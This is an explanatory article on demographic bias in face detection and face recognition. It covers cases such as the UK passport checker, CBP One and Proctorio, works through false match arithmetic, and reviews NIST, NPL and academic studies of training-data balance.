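The BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) tested the checker on 1,130 photographs of politicians from around the world. All the photographs met the official standards, so every warning was a mistake. The checker rated as poor 22% of the photographs of dark-skinned women, 14% of light-skinned women, 15% of dark-skinned men and 9% of light-skinned men. Being a woman therefore increased the chance of a poor rating about as much as having dark skin did. Kirstie Whitaker of the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the code and independently reproduced the results.

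The Home Office did not dispute the gap, but answered that more than nine million people had used the service, that the systems were improving and that the check was only indicative, since applicants could override it. The override worked for Elaine Owusu, a student whose five photographs had all failed, after she wrote a note saying her mouth was closed. But Hallam pointed out that the website also warned applicants that a photograph that broke the rules could cause problems with their application, and that this warning would put many people off. The UK's equality commission said it was disappointed that the government had gone ahead despite the evidence, according to Biometric Update's *UK knowingly deploys biased facial recognition passport checking system*.

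This error probably arose in the quality check that follows face detection, rather than in detection itself, because software that reports an open mouth has already located something it treats as a mouth. Its cause is unknown because the government declined to name the supplier and outsiders could not inspect the training data. The BBC's explanation that face systems need varied training images is right in general, but the test measured only the checker's verdicts, not their cause. Some of the warnings applicants reported, about reflections on the face or a face that was hard to tell apart from the background, also have a plausible optical cause.

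### CBP One

From January 2023, migrants at the US-Mexico border used a government phone app called CBP One to book appointments with border officers. The app required a live photograph at each use. Its Genuine Presence function checked that a living person was in front of the camera (Biometric Update, *CBP One app found to have issues vetting users, security vulnerabilities*).

Aid groups soon reported that the app often rejected photographs of Black and darker-skinned people. In the BBC's *At US border, tech issues plague new migrant applications*, Guerline Jozef of the Haitian Bridge Alliance described trying for up to an hour and a half to get the app to accept pictures of two families, without success. In Tijuana, a reporter for Marketplace's *U.S. Border Protection app causes tech headaches for asylum seekers* watched the app fail to separate an elderly Haitian woman's face from a dark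 background, then fail again after she turned towards a window for better light.

US Customs and Border Protection replied that the app "does not utilise facial recognition technology". An app without face recognition can still fail at face detection, because software that checks for a living person must find a face but need not identify it. The agency's statement to the BBC did not address whether darker-skinned people had more trouble.

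The best clue to the cause comes from a shelter in Reynosa, where helpers set up bright construction lights for people to shine on their faces while taking the picture. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the adults could then get through, but children under six still could not. If the same people succeed with more light, exposure is at least part of the problem. The children's failures suggest that it wasn't the only cause, though small children also find it hard to hold still.

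No one has published failure rates by skin tone for the app, and other faults make the effect of skin tone hard to isolate. Erika Pinheiro of the aid group Al Otro Lado, who reported the skin-tone problem, also mentioned old phones and weak internet connections and thought it was "probably a confluence of all those factors". The department's inspector general later found that the agency had not at first considered the design of Genuine Presence, or whether the supporting infrastructure was adequate. The summary of DHS OIG's *CBP Did Not Thoroughly Plan CBP One Risks and Opportunities Implement Improvements* lists crashes, frequent error messages and language barriers among the results, but does not mention skin tone. The audit supports the claim that the agency launched the photo check without enough thought, but it does not support any particular explanation of why the check failed.

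### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

During the pandemic, VU Amsterdam monitored students' home exams with Proctorio, a program that used face detection on the webcam image to check that someone was there. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, repeatedly got messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and the software removed her from exams, so she had to log in again. She eventually took exams with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023).

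Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the institute held that she had shown enough to establish a presumption of discrimination (PONT Data&Privacy, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated*, 2022). Both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced her, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. European case law let her rely on such general evidence because she had no real way to examine the software herself.

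The university then had ten weeks to rebut the presumption. It had already argued that its logs did not show she had exceptional trouble compared with other students, and that an outside study for the supplier had found no discrimination. The institute was not persuaded, because the university's data did not properly compare her with other students and the study was not public.

The final ruling of October 2023 instead found that VU had not discriminated through the software. According to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*, VU had by then shown that her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The institute did find that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, which it had left unaddressed for seven months. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023),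 VU Amsterdam apologised to her but described the finding more mildly, as a failure to handle the complaint "with sufficient care".

The ruling concerns one student's logins and does not establish that the detector worked equally well for everybody. The kiosk results also make it hard to treat glasses as an alternative explanation to skin tone, because the effects of the two can combine. In the equation for System B, a person of average age with the darkest skin in the sample has a failure probability of about 8% without glasses and about 37% with them. Someone with average skin tone and the same glasses has a probability of 9%. The equation assumes that the factors combine in a simple way, which Cook and colleagues did not test, and the kiosk was a different product from Proctorio. Still, a detector could fail on a dark-skinned student because of glasses that would cause a lighter-skinned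 student far less trouble. To find out whether this happened, the university would have needed failure rates for students with and without glasses in each range of skin tone.

### People with facial differences

In Connecticut, Autumn Gardiner went to get a new driving licence after getting married, and the state's software rejected one photograph after another while other people watched. Gardiner has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a rare genetic condition that affects muscles around the mouth and elsewhere in the face, according to Futurism's *DMV’s AI System Says Woman Doesn’t Have a Human Face*. "Here's this machine telling me that I don't have a human face," she said in WIRED's *When Face Recognition Doesn't Know Your Face Is a Face*.

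WIRED spoke to about half a dozen people with birthmarks, craniofacial conditions and other differences who had similar trouble with identity checks. Some could not access public or financial services. The interviews do not show how common this is, but a survey by the campaign group Face Equality International gives a rough idea for phones. Of the people with facial differences who had tried to unlock a phone with their face, 8% said it never worked. That figure does not separate phones that found no face from phones that found one but failed to match it.

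Missing training data is a more plausible explanation here than in the other cases. Even a very large collection of photographs may contain nobody with a particular rare syndrome, and reweighting the images cannot make up for a group that is absent. Schneier, in *Failures in Face Recognition*, blames engineers who considered only a narrow range of faces, and calls for backup systems that are easy to reach. But no outsider has shown which step rejected Gardiner's photographs. A rule requiring a closed mouth or a neutral expression could reject a face that the detector had found.

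Some checks would exclude people no matter how varied the training images were. Interface gives the example of apps that prompt the user to blink, to prove that the camera is not pointed at a photograph. People with Moebius syndrome, which weakens or paralyses the facial muscles, may be unable to blink.

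## Face matching: who is wrongly rejected and who is wrongly accepted

Once the detector has found a face, the matcher can still reject the right person or accept a stranger. These errors often have different causes, and false acceptances are harder to notice because the person they put at risk is usually somewhere else.

### From a face to a similarity score

A face's feature vector often holds several hundred numbers. They can serve as the coordinates of an arrow, and many systems compare two arrows by the cosine of the angle between them:

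similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In an invented example, two photographs of one employee give arrows 20° apart, which score 0.94, while a stranger's arrow is 80° from the employee's and scores 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to 60°, the system correctly accepts the employee and rejects the stranger.

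A score means little unless one knows which software produced it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that a score is not the probability that two faces match, and that some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others a scale from 300 to 10,000. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the lead researcher of the 2019 NIST study, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored them at 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from another company scored them at 0.56 but failed to match them. An operator who installs a new version of the software therefore has to set the threshold again.

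### Why a rare group can crowd together

Suppose a developer trains a network on random pairs of people, and one group makes up 2% of the people in the training set. Both people come from that group in 0.02², or 0.04%, of pairs. Exactly one does in 3.9% of pairs, almost a hundred times as many.

The network can separate the mixed pairs by any feature that most of the group share. Such a feature is useless for telling two members apart, and the network gets few pairs that would reward it for finding a better one. It may therefore place the whole group in one narrow region of the vector space, well away from everybody else. If two strangers from the group end up 50° apart, they score 0.64, and the threshold of 0.5 treats them as one person. (Many developers deliberately pick out difficult pairs, or compare each face with thousands of others at once. This reduces the imbalance, but a group with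 few people in the training set still offers few close comparisons.)

Crowding does not by itself cause more rejections. Two photographs of the same person may still lie very close together, so the software can easily accept members of a crowded group, rightly or wrongly.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false match rates differ between groups when an algorithm's similarity scores for one group are shifted relative to another's, which can happen if the training images under-represent that group. This explanation also fits NIST's search results, in which false matches between people of different sex or region of birth are generally at least ten times rarer than false matches within a group.

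However, rarity is probably not the whole explanation. Women tend to have higher false match rates than men, although they are not a small minority in most collections of photographs. Apple says the rate is also higher among children under 13 who use its Face ID phone lock, because their distinct facial features may not have fully developed.

### A door with 1,000 enrolled staff

A small false match rate can become a large risk when the software compares each visitor with many people. Take a door that identifies visitors against 1,000 enrolled staff, and let f be the false match rate for one comparison. A stranger stays outside only if all 1,000 scores fall below the threshold, so

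chance of admitting a stranger = 1 − (1 − f)^1000

If the false match rate f is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a stranger is wrongly matched to at least one of 1,000 enrolled faces is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. If the same camera, software and threshold are poor at telling apart people in the stranger's group, and f is 1 in 1,000 for that group, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

If visitors had to present a badge first, the software would compare each of them with a single stored face, and a stranger holding a stolen badge would get in 0.01% or 0.1% of the time, depending on the group. Few operators would worry about either rate, despite the tenfold difference. To admit only 1 stranger in 1,000, the badge-free door needs a false match rate of about 1 in a million per comparison.

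The calculation assumes that the software compares the stranger with every enrolled person separately, applies one threshold, and opens the door if any score reaches it. It also assumes that the stranger is not enrolled and makes one attempt, that no guard checks the result, and that each comparison has the same chance of a false match, independently of the others. Independence rarely holds exactly, because a stranger who resembles one employee probably resembles that employee's lookalikes too. False matches therefore cluster, which makes the chance of at least one lower than the formula gives.

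The 63% chance also holds only if all 1,000 staff belong to the group that the system separates poorly. If only 100 do, and the stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching each of the other 900, the chance of admission is 1 − 0.999^100 · 0.9999^900, or about 17%.

The formula does not work for some products. NIST notes that certain search algorithms adjust their scores to the enrolled gallery, or use an index instead of comparing the visitor with everyone enrolled. With some of these algorithms, the risk of a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

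### NIST's results since 2019

The 2019 study examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Most performed differently across demographic groups. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often varied by less than a factor of 3. False match rates were higher for women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young. Some algorithms from Asia were exceptions, which may reflect their training data.

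Those figures are for software that is at least seven years old, and algorithms have since become much better at recognising people. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, and recent algorithms ranked it first when he searched with later photographs, including one in full profile.

Despite this progress, the gaps in false matches remain in at least some products. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm submitted in March 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. By the door formula, a residents' entrance with 50 such women enrolled would admit a stranger from the same group about half the time.

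NIST's most recent demographic results, updated in December 2025, come from searches of a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. The photographs show roughly 350,000 adults, whom NIST divides into eight groups by sex and region of birth. NIST searched the gallery with about 858,000 good-quality application photographs. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return somebody. For each algorithm, NIST chose the threshold that made this rate 0.2% for Eastern European women.

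At those thresholds, one of NIST's example algorithms produced false alarms in about 40% of searches for East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In an example for West African women, the rate was 19 times as high. NIST also cites an algorithm for which the other groups' rates were within three times the rate for Eastern European women, so a large gap is not inevitable.

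These ratios depend on the make-up of the gallery as well as on the algorithm. The gallery contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, so an East Asian woman has more chances to match somebody from her own group. Dividing each false alarm rate by the number of people in the group roughly corrects for this. The 200-fold gap then shrinks to about 60-fold, and the 19-fold gap grows to about 50-fold. A building with a different mix of staff would have different false alarm rates with the same software.

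Critics have faulted NIST for testing on better photographs than real deployments produce. NIST accepts that its photographs do not cover every kind of poor quality, but points out that the large differences in false matches appear even with good portraits. Poor photographs may widen or narrow those differences, depending on the algorithm. False rejections depend much more on the picture. Besides the problems with dark skin and tall people, strong light can overexpose fair skin. Better lighting at a gate may therefore reduce false rejections but leave false matches largely unchanged.

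Age also affects who is wrongly rejected. Grother presents a test of Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm in which searches ten years after enrolment missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys enrolled as young teenagers. Their faces had changed since the reference photograph was taken, so a better camera at the gate could not have solved the problem.

### What Homeland Security measured

The Department of Homeland Security published results for its face recognition systems on 17 January 2025, having run most of the important tests at its Maryland Test Facility, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. At airport checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration's units compare a traveller's face with the photograph on an identity document. In a trial with more than 1,600 volunteers, matching succeeded more than 99% of the time overall. The lowest success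 rate was 98%, for volunteers who identified as Black or African American, Nextgov/FCW reported. An identity check took 23 seconds on average, and every group was within a few seconds of that.

As with face capture, the department found no significant differences between groups, though there could still be a modest gap that the trial was too small to confirm. A success rate of 98% means about twice as many failures as a rate of 99%, but in a small group that difference could be due to chance. If 400 of the volunteers were Black, for instance, a 2% failure rate would mean 8 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 4%.

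The good result at airport checkpoints does not extend to everything the department uses. According to MeriTalk, the report found differences between volunteers with lighter and darker skin across all eight methods it tested. The success rates also count only genuine travellers, so they measure wrongful rejection but not how often a traveller would pass with somebody else's document, where NIST finds the larger gaps.

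### How the choice of threshold changes the gap

Few tests report both kinds of error by group over a range of thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) does this for the Cognitec software that British police use to search photographs of people taken into custody. The laboratory recruited 401 people, mostly through agencies for actors and extras, and the rest from the police cadets. It photographed them in a studio and with phones and ordinary cameras, and almost all also took selfies. The gallery contained about 180,000 images, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups, so unequal group sizes in the gallery cannot explain the differences in error rates between groups.

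Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That result doesn't measure how the software handles people who are not in the gallery, since without a threshold it always returns somebody, so the laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. In the table, "missed" is the share of searches that failed to return a person who was in the gallery, and "false alarm" is the share that returned somebody although the person was absent.

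| Threshold | Missed: white | Missed: Asian | Missed: Black | False alarm: white | False alarm: Asian | False alarm: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

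As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference in false alarm rates between Black and white subjects falls from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rises from about 4 to well over 100. A critic or a vendor could quote whichever figure suits their argument. The difference better indicates how many people an error affects. The ratio at 0.80 is also very uncertain, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself.

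At the 0.90 setting, the false alarms disappear, but the software starts to miss people in some groups more often than in others. It missed the person in 13.1% of searches for Black subjects, 8.7% for white subjects and 2.1% for Asian subjects, and these differences are statistically significant. At a door, where a miss keeps an employee outside, this could be the least fair setting in the table, even though it would seem fair to an operator who looked only at false alarms.

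The figures for Black subjects also combine two problems. At 0.80, the false alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, the software missed 17.0% of searches for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, although the difference in misses narrowly falls short of statistical significance. Crowding could explain the women's results at 0.80 and those of Asian subjects, who had many false alarms and few misses. It doesn't explain the Black men's results well, because their scores seem to have run low even when the software compared two photographs of the same man.

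These false alarm rates come from a far larger gallery than a typical office has. If nearly all the false matches fell within the same group, a rate of 9.9% against 30,000 Black women implies a false match rate of roughly 1 in 300,000 per comparison. At a door with 1,000 Black women enrolled, the same software and threshold would admit a Black woman who isn't enrolled about once in 300 attempts. The difference between groups would remain, but it would matter much less there than in a national search.

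NIST suggests setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, since a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. This protects that group but increases missed matches in every group, and the increase may be largest in a different group.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, the software at its operational setting finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below achieve this, and those thresholds produce large gaps in false alarms between groups. The Home Office acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use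 the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The number of potential suspects is a poor measure of usefulness because a lower threshold adds innocent people to the list as well as guilty ones.

The police were also using an old version, and *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, in Biometric Update, quotes the vendor as saying that later upgrades had significantly reduced the bias. The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on that algorithm says that it can search with high accuracy at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups, though police will still have to choose one of those settings.

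### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Uber removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, from its platform in 2021 after his selfie checks kept failing. He brought a race discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, with support from the UK's equality commission and a couriers' union. The case ended in a financial settlement in March 2024.

Uber denied that automated facial verification caused his temporary loss of access, and said its process included human review. Because the parties settled, no tribunal tested the software for bias or decided why the checks failed. The case shows that a courier can lose work after failed face checks, but not how often the software rejects Black couriers or whether it rejects them more often than others.

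If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of failing, three failures in a row would happen only about once in 125,000 sets of three attempts, so the failures probably had a lasting cause. It could have been the software's response to his face, an unsuitable profile photograph, a poor phone camera or a mistaken reviewer.

A shortage of Black faces in the training data, which people often blame for cases like this, usually makes strangers within the group match each other too easily, according to NIST. That would not lock out a genuine user. But in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, another product did wrongly reject Black men most often at the strict threshold of 0.90. To choose between these explanations, a tribunal would have needed Uber's threshold and rejection rates by group, and the images and reviewers' decisions in Manjang's case.

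### Who bears the cost of a false match

Someone who is wrongly rejected knows it at once and can complain, but a false acceptance goes unreported because the impostor has no reason to report it and the account holder may never find out. An operator who relies on complaints could therefore think a system works especially well for a group whose faces it can hardly tell apart, because people in that group are rarely rejected.

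Everyone in a group with a high false match rate has weaker protection, even people the system has never rejected. If a phone's false match rate is 1 in 1,000 within one group and 1 in 100,000 within another, a thief from the owner's group is a hundred times as likely to unlock the phone in the first case. Owners cannot fix this by taking a better photograph. Close relatives are an extreme case, and they often have access to each other's phones. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins whose photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do. However, when the software searched for one twin, it never ranked the other higher.

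Sometimes an institution bears the loss from a false match. NIST mentions a pharmacy that controls access to drugs, where a false match could let through a fraudulent prescription, and an airline that boards passengers by face, where one could let a stowaway on.

When a system checks faces against a list of unwanted people, a false match harms the innocent visitor instead. NIST gives the example of a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with 500 known cheats. Even at a false match rate of 1 in a million, the staff can expect five false alarms a day. If the rate were a hundred times higher for one group, and everyone on the list belonged to that group, about 1 in 20 innocent visitors from that group would set off an alarm.

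The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. False matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, and noted that false-positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, according to FAS.

A police search puts people at risk if they are already in the gallery and resemble the suspect. As of March 2026, FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a face recognition error. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

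## How much of the face-recognition gap comes from training data

People often explain a group's higher error rate by its small share of the training images. A modest version of this claim is that errors on a group fall when its share rises. A strong version is that the small share is the whole cause, so a system trained on equal shares would have equal error rates. The modest version can be right even if the strong one is wrong.

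Researchers can test either version by training the same network separately on several image sets of the same size that differ only in their mix of people, then comparing the errors on one fixed test set. They can also keep the trained network and change the camera, the lighting or the threshold. If that changes the gap, the training images cannot be its only cause. Comparisons between companies' finished products are weaker evidence because the products differ in many ways at once.

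### Algorithms from East Asia and the West

People tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately than other faces, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in software. They used 13 algorithms entered in a 2006 US government test, five from China, Japan and Korea and eight from France, Germany and the United States. They put the similarity scores on a common scale and added them up within each region to create a combined East Asian algorithm and a combined Western one. They tested both on about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of white faces, with each pair matching a studio portrait against a photograph taken in uncontrolled light.

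At the low false match rates that security systems need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, or if their photographs were worse, both algorithms should have done worse on those faces.

The pattern was less consistent in a smaller test, which used 40 pairs from each group, all young adults, and measured accuracy over the full range of thresholds. Both algorithms did better on the white faces, the Western one by a much larger margin. Phillips and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could only guess at the cause. They think all the developers probably used a public image set that was 70% white and 22% East Asian, and that the East Asian developers may have added more local faces. This would fit both results.

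All of these algorithms predate modern neural networks, but Grother and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019. Many algorithms developed in China did not have the usual excess of false matches on East Asian faces, and some falsely matched them less often than white faces. In a NIST press release, Grother called this "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", but repeated that the study had not examined causes.

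The full study allows for "some other factor intrinsic to the development". One such factor could be selection, since a developer in Shanghai probably tests each new version on local faces and discards the versions that do badly. Networks trained on the same images can differ in how well they recognize faces from a particular group, so selection alone could narrow the gap.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

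The best-known evidence for the training-data explanation comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that guess from a single photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. This is not face recognition, because the products never compare two faces, so their errors are neither false matches nor false non-matches. Grother and colleagues complain that people have still widely cited the results as evidence about face recognition.

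The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and the test photographs were balanced by sex and skin type. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two public sets of face images that researchers use as benchmarks, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A developer who tests on these sets could easily overlook a gap, but the make-up of the sets does not show what the three companies trained on.

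In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, whose products had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. The three companies from the first audit had all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

Some critics had blamed the original gap on underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people. In Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Buolamwini replies that the improvements disprove the suggestion that physics is the core of the problem. IBM's accuracy on darker-skinned women rose from 65.3% to 83.5%. This is a good reply to the critics, because a better classifier evidently found enough detail in the benchmark's photographs, but it does not show what the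 companies changed. They may have added more varied training images, switched to a different network, or both. Communications of the ACM cautions that the follow-up does not prove that the first audit prompted the improvements, though it does show that large improvements were possible.

### Balancing the training set by race

In 2019, Mei Wang and four colleagues published a training set with 7,000 people in each of four groups, which they labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They also published a test set with 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group. They argued that bias arises because most face data sets consist mainly of white people. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues used both sets to test whether training on equal shares of each group leads to equal accuracy.

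They first trained networks on one group at a time. The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which each network correctly judged whether both images showed the same person. Each figure is an average over five trainings with the most accurate of four training methods.

| Trained only on | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African faces | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
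| Asian faces | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian faces | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian faces | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

Every network did best on the group it had trained on, which supports the modest version of the claim. But the networks trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces did better on Asian pairs than the network trained on Asian faces, and better on Indian pairs than the network trained on Indian faces. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs, which may have made them less useful for training. Training sets with equal numbers of people are therefore not necessarily equally useful.

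They then built 89 training sets with different racial mixes. Each had 5,000 people with 18 photographs per person. Four of the mixes gave these percentages of correct answers:

| African / Asian / Caucasian / Indian share | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 30 / 23 / 23 / 23 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
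| 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| 20 / 20 / 40 / 20 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 16.5 |

With equal shares, the network was still nine points more accurate on Caucasian pairs than on African ones. In the last two rows, the gap was 9.8 points with twice as many Caucasian as African people in training, and 5.8 points with twice as many African as Caucasian people. Changing the shares clearly affected the gap but did not eliminate it.

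Gwilliam and colleagues measure bias by the variance in accuracy across the four groups, and they conclude that a training set with slightly more African faces is fairer than a balanced one.

The evidence for that mix is weak. Twelve of the training sets had nearly the same number of Caucasian people, yet accuracy on Caucasian pairs ranged from 79.1% to 80.6%, so differences of about a point may be chance. Raising the Caucasian share to 30% also seemed to reduce the variance, to 11.4, although Caucasian pairs already had the highest accuracy. The balanced network's accuracy may just have been a little less even across groups than usual.

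Low variance alone is also an odd goal. The mix with the lowest variance was 25% African and 75% Asian, with no Caucasian or Indian people. It probably evened out the results partly by removing the advantage of the group that the other networks recognised best.

In a separate experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues enlarged one group's part of the training set either by adding five photographs of each person already in it or by adding half as many new people with ten photographs each. Both methods added the same number of images, but extra photographs of the same people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison. A developer who balances only the groups' shares of people, or only their shares of images, may therefore miss part of the benefit.

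### Balancing the training set by sex

Many face data sets contain more men than women. Women make up only about 27% of one common training set, according to *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020). In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested whether this imbalance explains why face recognition is usually less accurate for women. They drew seven subsets from each of two large image collections and trained a network on every subset with three training methods, 42 trainings in all. Five of the seven subsets had the same number of people and images, and ranged from all women to all men.

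The table shows how often the network rejected genuine pairs in one test set of white people's portraits, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The figures are for the most accurate combination of image collection and training method.

| Women in the training set | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women wrongly rejected | 5.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Men wrongly rejected | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 9.1% |

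Leaving one sex out of the training data seriously harmed recognition of that sex, especially for men, but most of the harm disappeared once that sex made up a quarter of the data. Raising the share of women from 25% to 50%, roughly the step from a typical data set to a balanced one, narrowed the gap between men and women from 2.7 points to 1.8. By this measure, under-representation accounted for about a third of women's disadvantage. On portraits of African Americans, the same step left the gap practically unchanged, at 1.2 to 1.3 points.

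In all four tests of this best combination, the gap was smallest when the training set was 75% women. (This result comes from the paper's tables and contradicts its abstract, according to which a set with more men minimises the gap.) In the table above, though, most of the narrowing between 50% and 75% women came from a rise in men's rejections, which nearly doubled, while women's fell by only about 0.1 points.

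Balancing a real data set usually means discarding images. When Albiero and colleagues removed men from the full data sets until the sexes were equally represented, the most accurate training method became less accurate for both women and men in six of eight tests. The two weaker methods often improved, so whether balancing helps may depend on how good the training method is.

### A face detector trained with groups left out

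Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, ran a similar experiment on a face detector. An annotator labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the people in 16,256 images from a popular face detection data set. About 71% were white, and the rest were Asian, Black or Indian. The researchers then trained a neural detector called YOLOv5 without one of the three smaller groups at a time. They kept the number of training images equal, matched the groups' test images for difficulty, and averaged the results of three trainings. The detector found the following percentages of the faces in the test set:

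| Group left out of training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Black | 91.1 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Indian | 90.8 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

When the training data left out Black faces, the detector found 83.5% of them, two to three points fewer than when the data left out another group. The gap in detection between Black and white faces was then 6.5 points, roughly double the 3 to 4 points that existed even when the training data included Black faces.

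The other groups fit the training-data explanation poorly. The detector found Asian and Indian faces just as often when it had trained without them, and it found both more often than white faces, which dominated the training set. Men also outnumbered women in the data, yet a detector trained on everybody found 76% of women's faces and 73% of men's.

These differences are small, each comes from three training runs, and Moussi and colleagues give no margins of error in their table. They also removed images with very small, blurred or hidden faces, so the results may not carry over to difficult pictures. Still, they changed the training images directly, which researchers studying commercial detectors could not do.

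### Cameras, skin and image quality

Dark skin reflects less light than fair skin, so underexposure affects it more. In the kiosk study by Cook and colleagues, the old detector's trouble with dark faces almost disappeared in carefully taken portraits.

Grother and colleagues found a similar reversal in matching. In US police portraits, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates of any group. In border-crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The algorithms had the same training images in both tests, so training data alone cannot explain the reversal. The police portraits follow a standard from the late 1990s, whose developers considered how to light both dark and light skin, while border officers have little time and less control over the light.

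The comparison is imperfect because African Americans and people born in Africa are different populations. Grother and colleagues also warn that the police result could instead reflect the time between two photographs of the same person. In a more controlled trial that they summarise, 525 volunteers were photographed with several camera systems. The cameras produced markedly different pictures of the same people, and volunteers who identified as Black had lower similarity scores between their own photographs.

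Image quality is a poor explanation for false matches, however, because the gaps persist in good portraits and the East Asian and Western algorithms differed on identical photographs. The effects of the camera and the training data are also hard to separate completely. A network trained on many underexposed photographs of dark-skinned faces may handle similar photographs better, so either better exposure or more such training data could fix the same failure.

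### Hairstyles and cosmetics

Long hair and make-up might explain why women's photographs are harder to match, because both can hide parts of the face and change from day to day. The trial with 525 volunteers offers some indirect support for this. Women scored lower than men when their two photographs were taken up to four years apart, and the differences between groups were not the same when both photographs were taken on one day.

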